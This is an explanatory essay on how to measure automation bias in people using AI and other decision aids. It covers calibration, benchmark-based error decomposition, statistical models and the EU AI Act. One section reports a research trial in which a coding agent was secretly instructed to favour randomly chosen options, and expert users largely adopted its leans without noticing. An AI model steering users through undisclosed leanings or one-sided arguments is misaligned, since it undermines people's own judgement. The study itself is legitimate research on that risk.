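A similar problem arises within one person. A doctor who reports 75% confidence in every reading and is right on 75% of them is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't show which readings are more likely to be wrong. A second score, average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones, measures how well a person tells the two apart, and it is zero for this doctor.

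### Confidence after wrong AI answers

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people gave one confidence rating, from 0 to 100, for all their answers. In the third, 450 people rated each answer on the same scale. The table shows confidence minus accuracy. Overall accuracy with the chatbot is the average of accuracy when it was right and accuracy when it was wrong.

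| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no chatbot | 65.3 | 45.8% | 19.5 |
| First experiment, chatbot available | 77.0 | 51.3% | 25.7 |
| Third experiment, no chatbot | 77.5 | 52.7% | 24.8 |
| Third experiment, chatbot available | 82.2 | 56.1% | 26.1 |
| Third experiment, chatbot right | about 82 | 74.4% | about 8 |
| Third experiment, chatbot wrong | about 82 | 37.7% | about 44 |

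People were overconfident even without the chatbot, so comparison with unaided work is as important for measuring beliefs as for measuring errors. The chatbot added about 6 points of overconfidence in the first experiment, but only about 1 point in the third, because accuracy rose nearly as much as confidence.

The last two rows show the damage more clearly. Confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, although accuracy was almost twice as high when it was right. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so they don't isolate how people felt after following a wrong answer. But if people following wrong answers had been much more doubtful than those following right ones, average confidence should have differed somewhat.

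In the first experiment, too, accuracy fell more than confidence. Each additional puzzle with a wrong chatbot answer lowered a typical participant's accuracy by an estimated 5.6 points, but their confidence by only 1.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

The average gap between users' confidence and their accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI was nearly always wrong, and users' confidence rose from 30% to 76% even as their accuracy fell, according to ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026).

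High confidence in a wrong answer may be reasonable, because participants did not know that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot. The slider is also imprecise, because a person who sets it at 77 may not mean that 77% of their answers are right. Asking "How many of the seven did you get right?" would avoid that ambiguity. Comparing rows for the same experiment is safer than interpreting the gaps themselves, because participants used the same slider throughout.

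Confidence did predict accuracy somewhat. In the third experiment, the odds that an answer was right were 22% higher for each additional 10 points of confidence. For a perfectly calibrated person, the odds would be 50% higher at 60% confidence than at 50%.

Behaviour could also change without much change in confidence. When people earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, they rejected 42% of the wrong chatbot answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control condition. Their confidence did not change significantly, so confidence ratings alone would not have shown most of that improvement.

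### Using the answers

Self-report is most valuable when researchers combine it with a record of choices. Suppose a pathologist is 90% sure of a first judgement and believes an aid is right 80% of the time on such cases, but switches to the aid's answer. By the pathologist's own estimates, the first judgement was more likely to be right. The switch and the estimates together are much better evidence of strong automation bias than the switch alone. A colleague who believed the same about the aid but was only 60% sure of their first judgement would be acting consistently with their beliefs by switching.

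This comparison requires users to rate their confidence before and after the advice, and to estimate the aid's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. Their explanations of why they followed the aid cannot replace these numbers.

If participants estimate at the start how many of the next 100 cases the aid will get right, the researcher can also use their answers in the decision benchmark instead of guessing their starting expectations. Participants should say how sure they are of the estimate, because a firm expectation should change less than a vague one after the aid gets a few cases right or wrong.

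Beliefs cannot show whether someone checked the evidence, and a person with accurate beliefs may still follow wrong advice they could have caught. The questions may also change behaviour, since asking how often an aid fails reminds people that it can. So, as with recall probes, the control group should also rate its confidence, and a randomly chosen part of each group should get none of the questions.

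## Combining the parts into one measure: a worked example

An invented experiment, extending the earlier weld example, shows how the control group, the benchmark and the perceptual record can be combined. Inspectors are randomly assigned to two groups and judge whether welds are sound or cracked. They have to click to open each weld's X-ray image. The control group has only the images, while the aided group also sees the aid's verdict.

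The numbers and assumptions are the same as before. Half the welds are clear and half are unclear. Inspectors working alone are right on 95% of the clear welds and 65% of the unclear ones, while the aid is right on 90% of both kinds. Nobody can tell which kind a weld is before opening its image.

### Three readings of one error rate

The table gives the error rates on the welds that the aid gets wrong.

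| | Clear welds | Unclear welds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Rational user of the aid | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Aided group | 20% | 100% | 60% |

The researcher uses Bayes' rule to calculate how a rational user would respond, with inputs from the control group and the aid's record. Without a control group, the researcher would have had to guess the 95% and the 65%.

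The aided group's result then has three readings. The raw error rate is 60%. The excess error, which is the part caused by the advice, is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. The part beyond the benchmark is 60 − 52.5 = 7.5 points. If $e_A$, $e_C$ and $e_B$ are the error rates of the aided group, the control group and the benchmark, the excess error splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{e_A - e_C}_{40} = \underbrace{(e_B - e_C)}_{32.5} + \underbrace{(e_A - e_B)}_{7.5}$$

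Only the last 7.5 points are over-reliance.

Published figures for "automation bias" may use any of the three readings. Kahn and colleagues used the first when they coded every case of following incorrect advice as automation bias. They also counted how often people rejected correct advice, and found this significantly more common among both the cadets and the public. Those rejections don't affect any of the three readings, which use only cases where the aid is wrong.

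### Adding the record of who looked

All 7.5 points come from the clear welds, where the aided group erred on 20% and the rational user on 5%. Suppose the click log shows that the aided inspectors left 10.5% of images unopened. The 200 errors per 1,000 answers on clear welds with wrong advice then break down as follows.

In 105 cases, the inspector followed the aid without opening the image. About five of these inspectors would have misread it anyway, so not looking accounts for 100 errors, or 10 percentage points of weak automation bias. In the other 895 cases, the inspector opened the image. At the control group's rate of 5%, about 45 of these inspectors misread it and had no reason to doubt the aid. Another 50 followed the aid although the image contradicted it, which adds 5 points of strong automation bias. Averaged over clear and unclear welds, weak bias accounts for 5 of the 7.5 points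 and strong bias for 2.5.

The log alone would show that 95 people opened the image and followed the aid. Splitting them into 45 and 50 requires the control group. The split gives only totals, because nobody can tell which of the 95 misread the image. It also assumes that people read an image equally well whether or not they have just seen a wrong verdict.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) provides real figures of this kind from the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. Among participants with incorrect alerts, 46% missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the reference that would have exposed it, as did 35% of participants with no alerts. Labelling the whole 46% as strong bias would blame the software for many errors that students also make without it.

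Even among the 50 inspectors, some may not have known that the image contradicted the aid. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, four of the five students in this position had looked at the information without registering what it showed. If the same share held for the inspectors, only ten of the 50 would have knowingly deferred to the aid, and strong bias would account for 1 point on clear welds instead of 5. Five students are far too few to support that estimate, but the difference is large enough to justify a recall probe.

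Relying on the aid also prevents some errors. Inspectors cannot tell when the aid is right, so we assume they skip images and defer just as often on those welds. When the aid is right about a clear weld, the aided group then gets 95.8% correct, slightly more than the rational user's 95%, because some inspectors who would have misread the image follow the aid instead. Over all welds, the aided group gets 92.1% correct, slightly less than the rational user's 92.5%. The 7.5 points of over-reliance when the aid is wrong therefore add about four errors per 1,000 welds overall.

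### When opening the image has a cost

So far, the benchmark leaves out the time and effort of opening an image. An inspector who follows the aid without looking is right 90% of the time, and one who opens every image and makes the best use of it is right 92.5% of the time. In 1,000 welds, the second inspector corrects an average of 47.5 of the aid's errors but rejects good advice an average of 22.5 times, for a net gain of 25 correct answers.

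By the rule for when to check, opening an image is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.5% of the loss from an error, which is $25 for a $1,000 error. If it costs more, the rational policy is to follow the aid without looking, which leads to an error on every weld the aid gets wrong. The benchmark is then 100%, and the aided group's 60% is 40 points below it instead of 7.5 points above, so the same behaviour now counts as relying on the aid too little.

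The table classifies 2,000 answers on welds where the advice was wrong, half of them clear, for a cheap check and an expensive one. Each check's cost is expressed as a share of the loss from an error.

| Weld | Opened the image? | Followed the aid? | Answers | Warranted if a check costs 1%? | Warranted if a check costs 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No | Yes | 105 | No (weak bias) | Yes |
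| Clear | Yes, and misread it | Yes | 45 | Yes | Following yes, opening no |
| Clear | Yes, and it contradicted the aid | Yes | 50 | No (strong bias) | No (strong bias) |
| Clear | Yes, and it contradicted the aid | No | 800 | Yes | Rejecting yes, opening no |
| Unclear | No | Yes | 105 | Following yes, not opening no | Yes |
| Unclear | Yes | Yes | 895 | Yes | Following yes, opening no |
| Either | No | No | 0 | No | No |

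Only weak bias depends on the cost of a check. Once an inspector has opened the image, that cost can't be recovered, so ignoring what the image shows is a mistake however high the cost was. The last row is empty here but would not always be in practice, because some people reject advice on principle. If they do so without opening the image, they have no evidence against a verdict that is right 90% of the time.

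An error count is misleading for the 105 unopened images of unclear welds. The inspectors should have looked, since checking was easy and they could not know that the weld was unclear. But following the aid would still have been the right decision after looking, so their carelessness did not reduce accuracy. All 105 errors were ones that a careful person would also have made.

Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias excludes evidence that takes unreasonable effort to reach. In this example, effort is unreasonable if it exceeds 2.5% of an error's loss, but that limit depends on the mix of welds and on what the inspectors know before opening the image. If they could recognise clear welds beforehand, a check would be worth up to 5% of an error's loss on clear welds and nothing on the others. A researcher therefore has to know what participants could see before they decided whether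 to check.

### Estimating the numbers from real answers

In real data, the error rates depend on which people and which cases happened to be in the experiment. The usual way to allow for both is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people differ from each other and how much cases do. For wrong-advice cases, a suitable one is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + \beta_2 U_j + \beta_3 A_i U_j + u_i + v_j + w_j A_i$$

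Here $A_i$ is 1 if person $i$ has the aid and $U_j$ is 1 if weld $j$ is unclear. The term $u_i$ is how error-prone the person is, $v_j$ is how hard the weld is, and $w_j$ is how misleading the aid is on that weld compared with others. The product $A_i U_j$ lets the aid's effect differ between clear and unclear welds.

Researchers tend to leave out the effects for cases. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that they should be included because the researcher could have chosen other words, pictures or situations. Without these effects, the result applies only to the cases in the experiment.

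The number of welds can matter more than the number of inspectors. Suppose the gap between the aided group and the benchmark varies from weld to weld with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the experiment contains ten welds with wrong advice. The choice of welds alone then gives the average gap a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, and a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. The 7.5 points of over-reliance could therefore be due to which welds were chosen, and recruiting even 10,000 inspectors would not reduce that margin. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 96 different welds with wrong advice.

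No single inspector has to see every item. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 people judged whether texts were written by a person or an AI, with explanations produced by various methods. They completed 7,455 trials, about 11 each, and all conditions used the same 678 texts. The statistical model included a term for each person and each text. It also let each method's effect differ between human and AI texts, because a pilot study had suggested that some explanations pushed people towards answering "human".

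Researchers can easily test whether cases differ enough to matter. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, compared models with and without effects for participants and images, and the effects improved the fit by more than chance could plausibly explain. *(De)Noise* (2024), a study of inconsistency between decision makers, found the same for participants and the apartments they judged. It also checked its results using standard errors clustered by both participant and apartment, a sensible precaution because models with two sets of effects sometimes fail to converge.

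The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues illustrates two problems. They modelled each expert's final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's earlier estimate, which got a weight of 0.55, and the AI's prediction, which got 0.44. Both weights were highly significant, but the model included an effect for each participant and not for each image. Since the AI made one prediction per image, the evidence for its weight comes from 20 predictions, although the model treats it as coming from 560 answers. The 0.44 is also hard to interpret. An accurate AI's prediction and an expert's careful second estimate both tend towards the true value, so the AI's prediction would get some positive weight even if the experts had never seen it.

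The three readings are differences between percentages, but such a model works in odds, where the rise from 5% to 20% on clear welds is a 4.75-fold increase. Researchers should therefore convert the model's predictions back into percentages before subtracting. If everyone errs on some type of case, as the aided group does on unclear welds, the estimated odds are infinite. A Bayesian model with a mild prior keeps the estimate finite.

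### Uncertainty in the benchmark

The benchmark is also an estimate, and it can change abruptly. Suppose inspectors in the control group are right in 95% of 200 answers on clear welds, and the aid is right on 90% of 100 clear welds in a test. The difference of 5 points has a standard error of about 3.4 points, even if all the answers are independent, so there is roughly a 7% chance that the aid is actually more accurate than the inspectors on clear welds. If it is, the rational user should follow it on every weld, which raises the benchmark's error rate from 52.5% to 100% and changes the group's result from over-reliance of 7.5 points to under-reliance of 40 points.

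An ordinary margin of error describes this badly, because the plausible values form two separate clusters. The bootstrap works better. It draws many random samples from the experiment's own data and recalculates everything for each one. The researcher can then report that the group over-relies in, say, 93% of the samples. Because the control group's answers are used to calculate both the excess error and the benchmark, the researcher should recalculate both from the same sample.

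Guo and colleagues bootstrap their benchmark by resampling individual answers, which treats their example of 200 people with 20 answers each as 4,000 unrelated observations. Resampling people and cases, each with all of their answers, would give more accurate and usually wider intervals.

Measuring losses in the task's payoff makes the jump matter less, because the loss is small on either side of it when the aid and the inspectors are almost equally accurate. An uncertain benchmark can therefore show quite firmly that the inspectors' error is minor, even if it leaves unclear whether they rely on the aid too much or too little.

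### People change as they use the aid

Using a single excess error also means assuming that the aid's effect stays the same throughout. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose estimating four effects at each point in time, which the example of the inspectors can illustrate.

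Suppose inspectors using the aid for the first time err on 45% of the welds for which its advice is wrong, and this rate rises to 60% after they have inspected 200 welds with the aid. The control group stays at 20%. The immediate effect of the aid is 25 percentage points, the habituation effect is 15, and the global effect, which is their sum, is 40. If the experimenter then takes the aid away and the inspectors err on 26% of the same kind of welds, the skilling effect is 6 points, because using the aid has made them worse at working alone.

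Many experimenters switch the aid on and off at random from case to case, so that each person serves as their own control. In this example, they might compare 60% with 26% and report an excess error of 34 points instead of 40. Wang and Baiocchi show that such designs give biased estimates when people rely more on the aid over time, tire of alerts, or gradually learn how far to trust it.

Earlier AI advice can also distort the benchmark. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave clinicians four patient cases, with AI advice on all but one chosen at random. The researchers used the unaided decisions to simulate how good decisions would have been if everyone had always followed the AI. This is a good use of unaided answers, especially when treatments are too complex to mark as right or wrong. But a randomly placed unaided case comes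 after at least one aided case three times out of four. Three aided cases will hardly erode a clinician's skill, though they may give the clinician ideas that affect the unaided decision. In a long experiment, inspectors who had lost some skill would have more reason to defer to the AI, and a benchmark based on their unaided answers would count too much of that deference as justified.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a design in which some people always have the aid, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. This separates all four effects but usually makes the estimates less precise. If only the overall excess error is needed, two separate groups are simpler and can be more efficient.

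### Attention as an explanation for the errors

Mediation analysis, the textbook method for using a record of attention to estimate how much of the aid's effect passes through it, is unsound here because people decide for themselves whether to look, and the aid affects different people's decisions differently. The method estimates the aid's effect on errors with and without adjusting for how much people looked, and attributes the difference to looking. This would be sound if looking were random among people with the aid and among people without it.

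Suppose that half the inspectors are careful and misread 1% of clear welds, and the other half are hasty and misread 9%. Without the aid, everybody has to open every image, so the error rate is 5%. With the aid, the careful inspectors still open every image but the hasty ones open only half. People now misread 3.7% of the images they open. The aid seems to have made people better at reading welds, but the rate fell only because the hasty inspectors opened fewer images. Adjusting for who looked would include this false improvement in the result.

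In the prescribing experiment, students spent 34% of their time on the drug references when they had no alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. These averages exclude the 35% of scenarios in which students opened no reference. Students who missed the dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time on the references, while those who caught it spent 28.4%. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* concludes that reduced checking very likely caused errors.

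That is plausible for students who never opened the relevant page, since they could hardly have learned what was on it. The difference in reading time is weaker evidence. More conscientious students may both read longer and know more about drugs. Catching the error may also have caused the longer reading, because students who notice a problem may keep reading to confirm it, as students in the life-support task seem to have done.

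To avoid this problem, the study could randomly assign some inspectors to a third group that has the aid and an image that opens automatically. If they treat the image as the other inspectors did, their error rate on clear welds should be about 11% instead of 20%, and the difference is the effect of leaving images unopened. If it is still near 20%, the inspectors who would have skipped the image are probably ignoring it when it opens. A less intrusive version randomly varies the effort of opening the image, for instance by requiring one click from some inspectors and a ten-second wait from others, and compares the two groups' error rates.

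### One number or several

Researchers have good reasons to agree on a single index. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged reliance from the advice and the final answer, ten also used the first answer, and two judged it by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Results from different schemes are hard to compare, and a researcher with a choice of scores can pick the most striking one. A hospital choosing between two aids also needs to know which is better overall.

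The most defensible index is the loss compared with the best available policy, counting both errors and checks. The table gives the total loss per 1,000 welds, where 1 is the loss from one error.

| Policy | A check costs 1% of an error | A check costs 4% of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid without looking | 100 | 100 |
| Open every image and use it ideally | 85 | 115 |
| Aided group | 88 | 115 |
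| Control group | 210 | 240 |

The aided group loses about 3 more than the best policy if each check adds a small loss, and about 15 more if each check adds a large one. The index is easy to interpret, and its weights come from the losses in the task rather than the researcher's preferences. It also lets readers compare this excess loss with the loss from working without the aid, which is much larger.

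But the combined measure does not show what to fix. When checks are cheap, most of the aided group's loss of 3 comes from unopened images, and some comes from inspectors who ignored what they saw. A different group could open every image, wrongly overrule the aid in four or five disagreements over unclear welds per 1,000, and lose the same amount. The aided group needs to open more images, while the other group needs to defer to the aid more often. When checks are expensive, the aided group's main fault is opening too many images.

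Guo and colleagues found such a hidden difference in the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which some people made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and others saw the AI's from the start. The two groups performed about equally well, but those who predicted first lost less performance by relying on the AI too much or too little, and slightly more by relying on it in the wrong cases. A single performance score would not have shown either difference.

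An index that averages an error rate, a gaze score and a trust rating would be worse, because there is no clear basis for choosing the weights. A training course that lowered trust ratings could then appear to reduce automation bias even if people kept making the same errors. Even a single behavioural score can reflect more than bias. Rosbach and colleagues used their reliance score as a stand-in for both automation bias and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure one sees), but the score also rises when a pathologist sensibly moves towards a better estimate.

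The loss index is therefore a reasonable summary measure for deciding whether to use an aid, but researchers need the separate figures for weak bias, strong bias and unjustified rejection to decide how to improve its use.

### What a report should state

A reader who wants to recalculate any of these figures needs more than most papers provide. Raees and Papangelis found, for example, that researchers often fail to relate their reliance scores to how hard the task was. A full report would state:

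- the aid's accuracy on each kind of case, where its errors came from, and what participants had been told or could have learned about them;
- how many people took part, how many different wrong-advice cases there were, and how well people did on each without the aid;
- whether the researchers randomised people or individual cases, and how much experience of the aid each person had before each wrong-advice case;
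- the number of right and wrong answers in every group, separately for right and wrong advice, with the denominator of every rate;
- the benchmark's inputs and their sources, the cost assigned to each kind of error and to a check, and how far the conclusion changes over a plausible range of costs;
- what evidence people could open, how much effort it took, how often each group opened it, and what they could recall of it;
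- the statistical model, the estimated variation between people and between cases, and an interval for each of the three readings;
- any exclusions and missing records, such as the 100 scenarios out of 466 for which the analysis of the prescribing experiment had no usable reading time.

Most of this fits in one data file with a row for each answer, giving the person, the case, the correct answer, the advice, the response and what the person opened. With that file, somebody who thinks a check should count as 4% of an error instead of 1% can recalculate the results without running the experiment again.

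## Measuring deference when no correct answer is known

An analyst evaluating a programme for farmers can measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per dollar spent. Both are defensible, and the choice may determine whether the programme looks like a success. If the analyst adopts the measure an AI agent recommends, a researcher can't score that choice as right or wrong.

Without a known correct answer, no advice can be classed as wrong, so excess error and relative self-reliance are undefined. Agreement and switching rates can still be measured, but agreement includes people who would have made the same choice without the advice. Switching requires an answer from before the advice, which people often don't have on a judgement call.

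Legal decisions have the same problem. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the only criterion for assessing the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. Deference is hard to measure in open-ended text for a different reason. A language model's draft may have accurate facts, a gap in its logic and a tone that is a matter of taste, and the user may keep a third of it.

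### Randomising the recommendation

Researchers can still measure how much the aid influences people by letting chance decide what it recommends. If some participants have an aid that favours option A and the rest have one that favours option B, the aid's influence is

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{aid favours A}) - P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{aid favours B})$$

The result is 0 if people ignore the recommendation and 1 if everybody follows it. Each group serves as the other's control. The measure can be used without knowing which option is better, or whether either is better.

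If $f$ is the share of people who choose what their aid favours, averaged over the two groups, the formula simplifies to $2f - 1$. People who ignore the aid match it half the time by chance, so an $f$ of 50% means the aid had no influence.

The aid must be able to argue honestly for either option, because a weak argument for one would lower the measured deference. The design measures only the effect of what the aid recommends. If the aid draws everyone's attention to the same two options and away from a third, both groups change in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal that influence.

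### The October 2026 trial

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

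The participants spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate what an advisory programme had achieved for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysis required four decisions, after which they recommended whether to roll the programme out or discontinue it. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent which options to favour, but also to stay honest, not to alter the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

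*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA gives the share of participants who followed the lean on each analytical decision.

| Decision | Options | Followed the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By production, or each farm equally | 90% |
| Comparison method | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences (comparing changes over time) | 82% |
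| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

Overall, participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, an influence of 72 percentage points. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent favoured, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whichever way the agent leaned. Half of those choices matched the lean by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

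The coin settled 72% of the decisions, but it should have matched the participant's own unaided choice in about half of those. If the participants whom the lean didn't move also chose as they would have alone, the agent changed about 36% of the decisions. All three figures (86%, 72% and 36%) correctly describe the same behaviour, but a reader who sees only the 86% could easily mistake it for the share of decisions the agent overturned.

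Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its view switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. These percentages come from few decisions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, which would leave about 46 of the 200 analytical ones, or roughly two dozen for each percentage. The 54-point gap is still far too large to be chance. It is smaller than the 72-point gap for all decisions, which fits the idea that stating a view first gives some protection, but the participants who did so may instead have had firmer views.

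### The final recommendation

The agent's lean had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of participants recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the programme. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value.

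The 18-point gap is weak evidence of an effect, and it gives no reason to conclude that there isn't one. With about 25 people in each group, its 95% interval runs from roughly −9 to +45 points. Participants also had less freedom by this stage, because they had a numerical estimate and a 3–4% threshold for the productivity improvement that would justify a rollout.

The agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%. This result needs confirming with new participants, since 50 people spread over the 16 possible combinations of four coin flips leaves only about three people per combination. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a researcher who randomised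 only the last recommendation could miss most of an agent's influence on it.

### What the participants reported

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The lean had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who rated the recommendation as more the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

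The 15% is less damning than it seems, because people justifying a choice normally give their reasons without naming the colleague who suggested them. The 77% also lacks a baseline. There are a limited number of standard arguments for measuring yield per hectare, and some participants would have used them anyway. A fairer figure would compare participants who chose an option after an agent argued for it with participants who chose the same option when no agent had.

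Still, experts' accounts of what influenced them can be unreliable. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The prices affected their valuations as much as those of undergraduates, but the estate agents largely denied this, while the students admitted it. In Anthropic's trial, no participant suspected that the AI agent's position had been set in advance, and those who always followed it were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

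### Influence is not yet bias

Both options were defensible by design, so following the agent never led to a wrong analytical choice. TecnoAndroid objects that following a sound and persuasive argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. The inspector's rule from the weld example strengthens this objection, because a person with no view of their own should always follow an adviser who is even slightly better than chance. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Many probably had no opinion when the agent first gave advice, and they had no reason to think the advice was random. A rational participant who was undecided might have followed it in 100% of cases.

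The trial contains one test with a built-in norm. Herdağdelen and colleagues checked how often people recommended a policy that didn't fit their own estimate of the programme's effect. Such a recommendation is inconsistent whichever policy is better. The agent's lean raised the rate by 23 points, but with a p-value of 0.110 this could be chance. A larger trial built around this outcome would come closer to measuring bias than one that estimated the 86% more precisely.

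Researchers could also separate persuasion from deference by having the agent give its reasons to some participants and only its preference to others. If both groups follow the agent equally often, its reasons had little effect. Researchers could also tell participants at the end that a coin flip had set the agent's position, and let them revise their choices. This would remove the grounds for deferring to the agent's judgement but leave its arguments intact, so participants who had deferred would have a reason to reconsider. Some of them would keep their choices anyway out of pride or fatigue, so this test would understate deference.

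There is also some evidence of neglect. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and its influence lay in "making the case for only one option". Asking about alternatives would have been a waste of time if both options had led to the same recommendation, but the analytical choices seem to have largely decided the outcome.

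A different problem arises when many people use the same agent. When it was not instructed to favour anything, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose two analysts evaluate a programme separately, making four decisions with two options each. If each analyst is equally likely to choose either option, they will make identical choices about 6% of the time. If both favour the same option on each decision and choose it 86% of the time, that rises to 33%. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, although each analyst may have behaved reasonably.

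The trial probably overstates the everyday effect, because the researchers strengthened the agent's leans. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after 17 participants had started, although an effect as large as 72 points hardly depends on the choice of analysis.

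The trial also does not show that people would be better off without the agent. Of the 11 other analysts who worked without it, six made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But the 11 had chosen not to use the agent and had less experience on average, so they cannot replace a randomised control group.

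### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

A researcher can report that a system influenced people without deciding whether they were biased, but a court may have to decide. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable the people who oversee these systems "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is the only psychological bias the Act names and that, as far as they know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

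Although the duty is worded in terms of awareness, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. If the measures must work, the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence that a provider failed in its duty, and that failure can lead to a substantial fine.

Automation bias would be hard to prove in a legal case, because a case usually concerns one oversight failure and perhaps one decision, while establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations. Investigators could re-enact the oversight process as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that to be prohibitively expensive and slow.

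They also doubt that the parties would agree on what an unbiased decision would have been. In an example they take from Langer and colleagues, the provider of a hiring system defines fairness as selecting minority groups at a rate at least 80% of the best-performing group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's definition, but the employer may still judge the process fair. EU non-discrimination law has so far relied more on context than on such statistics, and the person overseeing the system has to respect that law as well as the provider's threshold.

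If that person approves the list, they seem to have overlooked clear evidence of a fault under the provider's definition, but to have used their judgement under the employer's. The employer's view is better supported here, because the most even split of seven interviews between ten men and ten women is four to three. That is a ratio of 75%, so every possible list of seven fails the 80% rule. An overseer who noticed this would be right to ignore the warning.

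### Experts, records and a standardised test

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable proof. An expert could review the conditions of oversight, including what the overseers had been told about automation bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention. The material for this review would come from the technical documentation, record-keeping and transparency that the Act requires.

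Time stamps are better evidence of neglect than of deference. If a recruiter approved 40 rejections in two minutes, it's clear that the recruiter didn't read the applications, even if no one knows which candidates were best. But if the recruiter spent ten minutes on each application and always agreed with the system, the time stamps don't show whether the recruiter agreed after careful review or deferred.

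Laux and Ruschemeier leave open whether a standardised test would help. They compare it with the Implicit Association Test for unconscious bias, and psychologists still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour. Their comparison is about testing people, but testing the whole oversight arrangement looks more promising. An employer could give its recruiters a set of old applications and randomise whether the system recommends inviting or rejecting each candidate. Comparing the recruiters' decisions under the two recommendations would show how far the recommendation determines the outcome, without anyone having to agree on who deserved an interview.

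The result would also say something about a single disputed decision. If recruiters reject a share $a$ of candidates when the system recommends rejection and a share $b$ of the same candidates when it recommends an invitation, then among the rejections that followed a recommendation to reject, the share that the opposite recommendation would have prevented is at least

$$\frac{a - b}{a}$$

With $a$ at 70% and $b$ at 40%, this share is 43%. It exceeds 50% only if the recommendation more than doubles the rejection rate. In Anthropic's trial, where the corresponding rates were 86% and 14%, the share would be 84%. These figures are averages, so a recruiter who is more careful than most could fairly object to being judged by them.

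The test would have to take place under working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that the organisation using the system (the deployer) controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload, although Article 14 places the duty on the provider. A test in the provider's laboratory could miss a bias that appears when a recruiter has 200 applications to finish by Friday. The test should also include some cases with agreed answers, to detect people who reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that the law could encourage providers to make overseers too sceptical, which would harm people when overseers overturn correct decisions about them.

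They write that testing every oversight arrangement might be the gold standard, but that lawmakers and standards bodies are unlikely to require anything so costly. They propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. A cheaper option is a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

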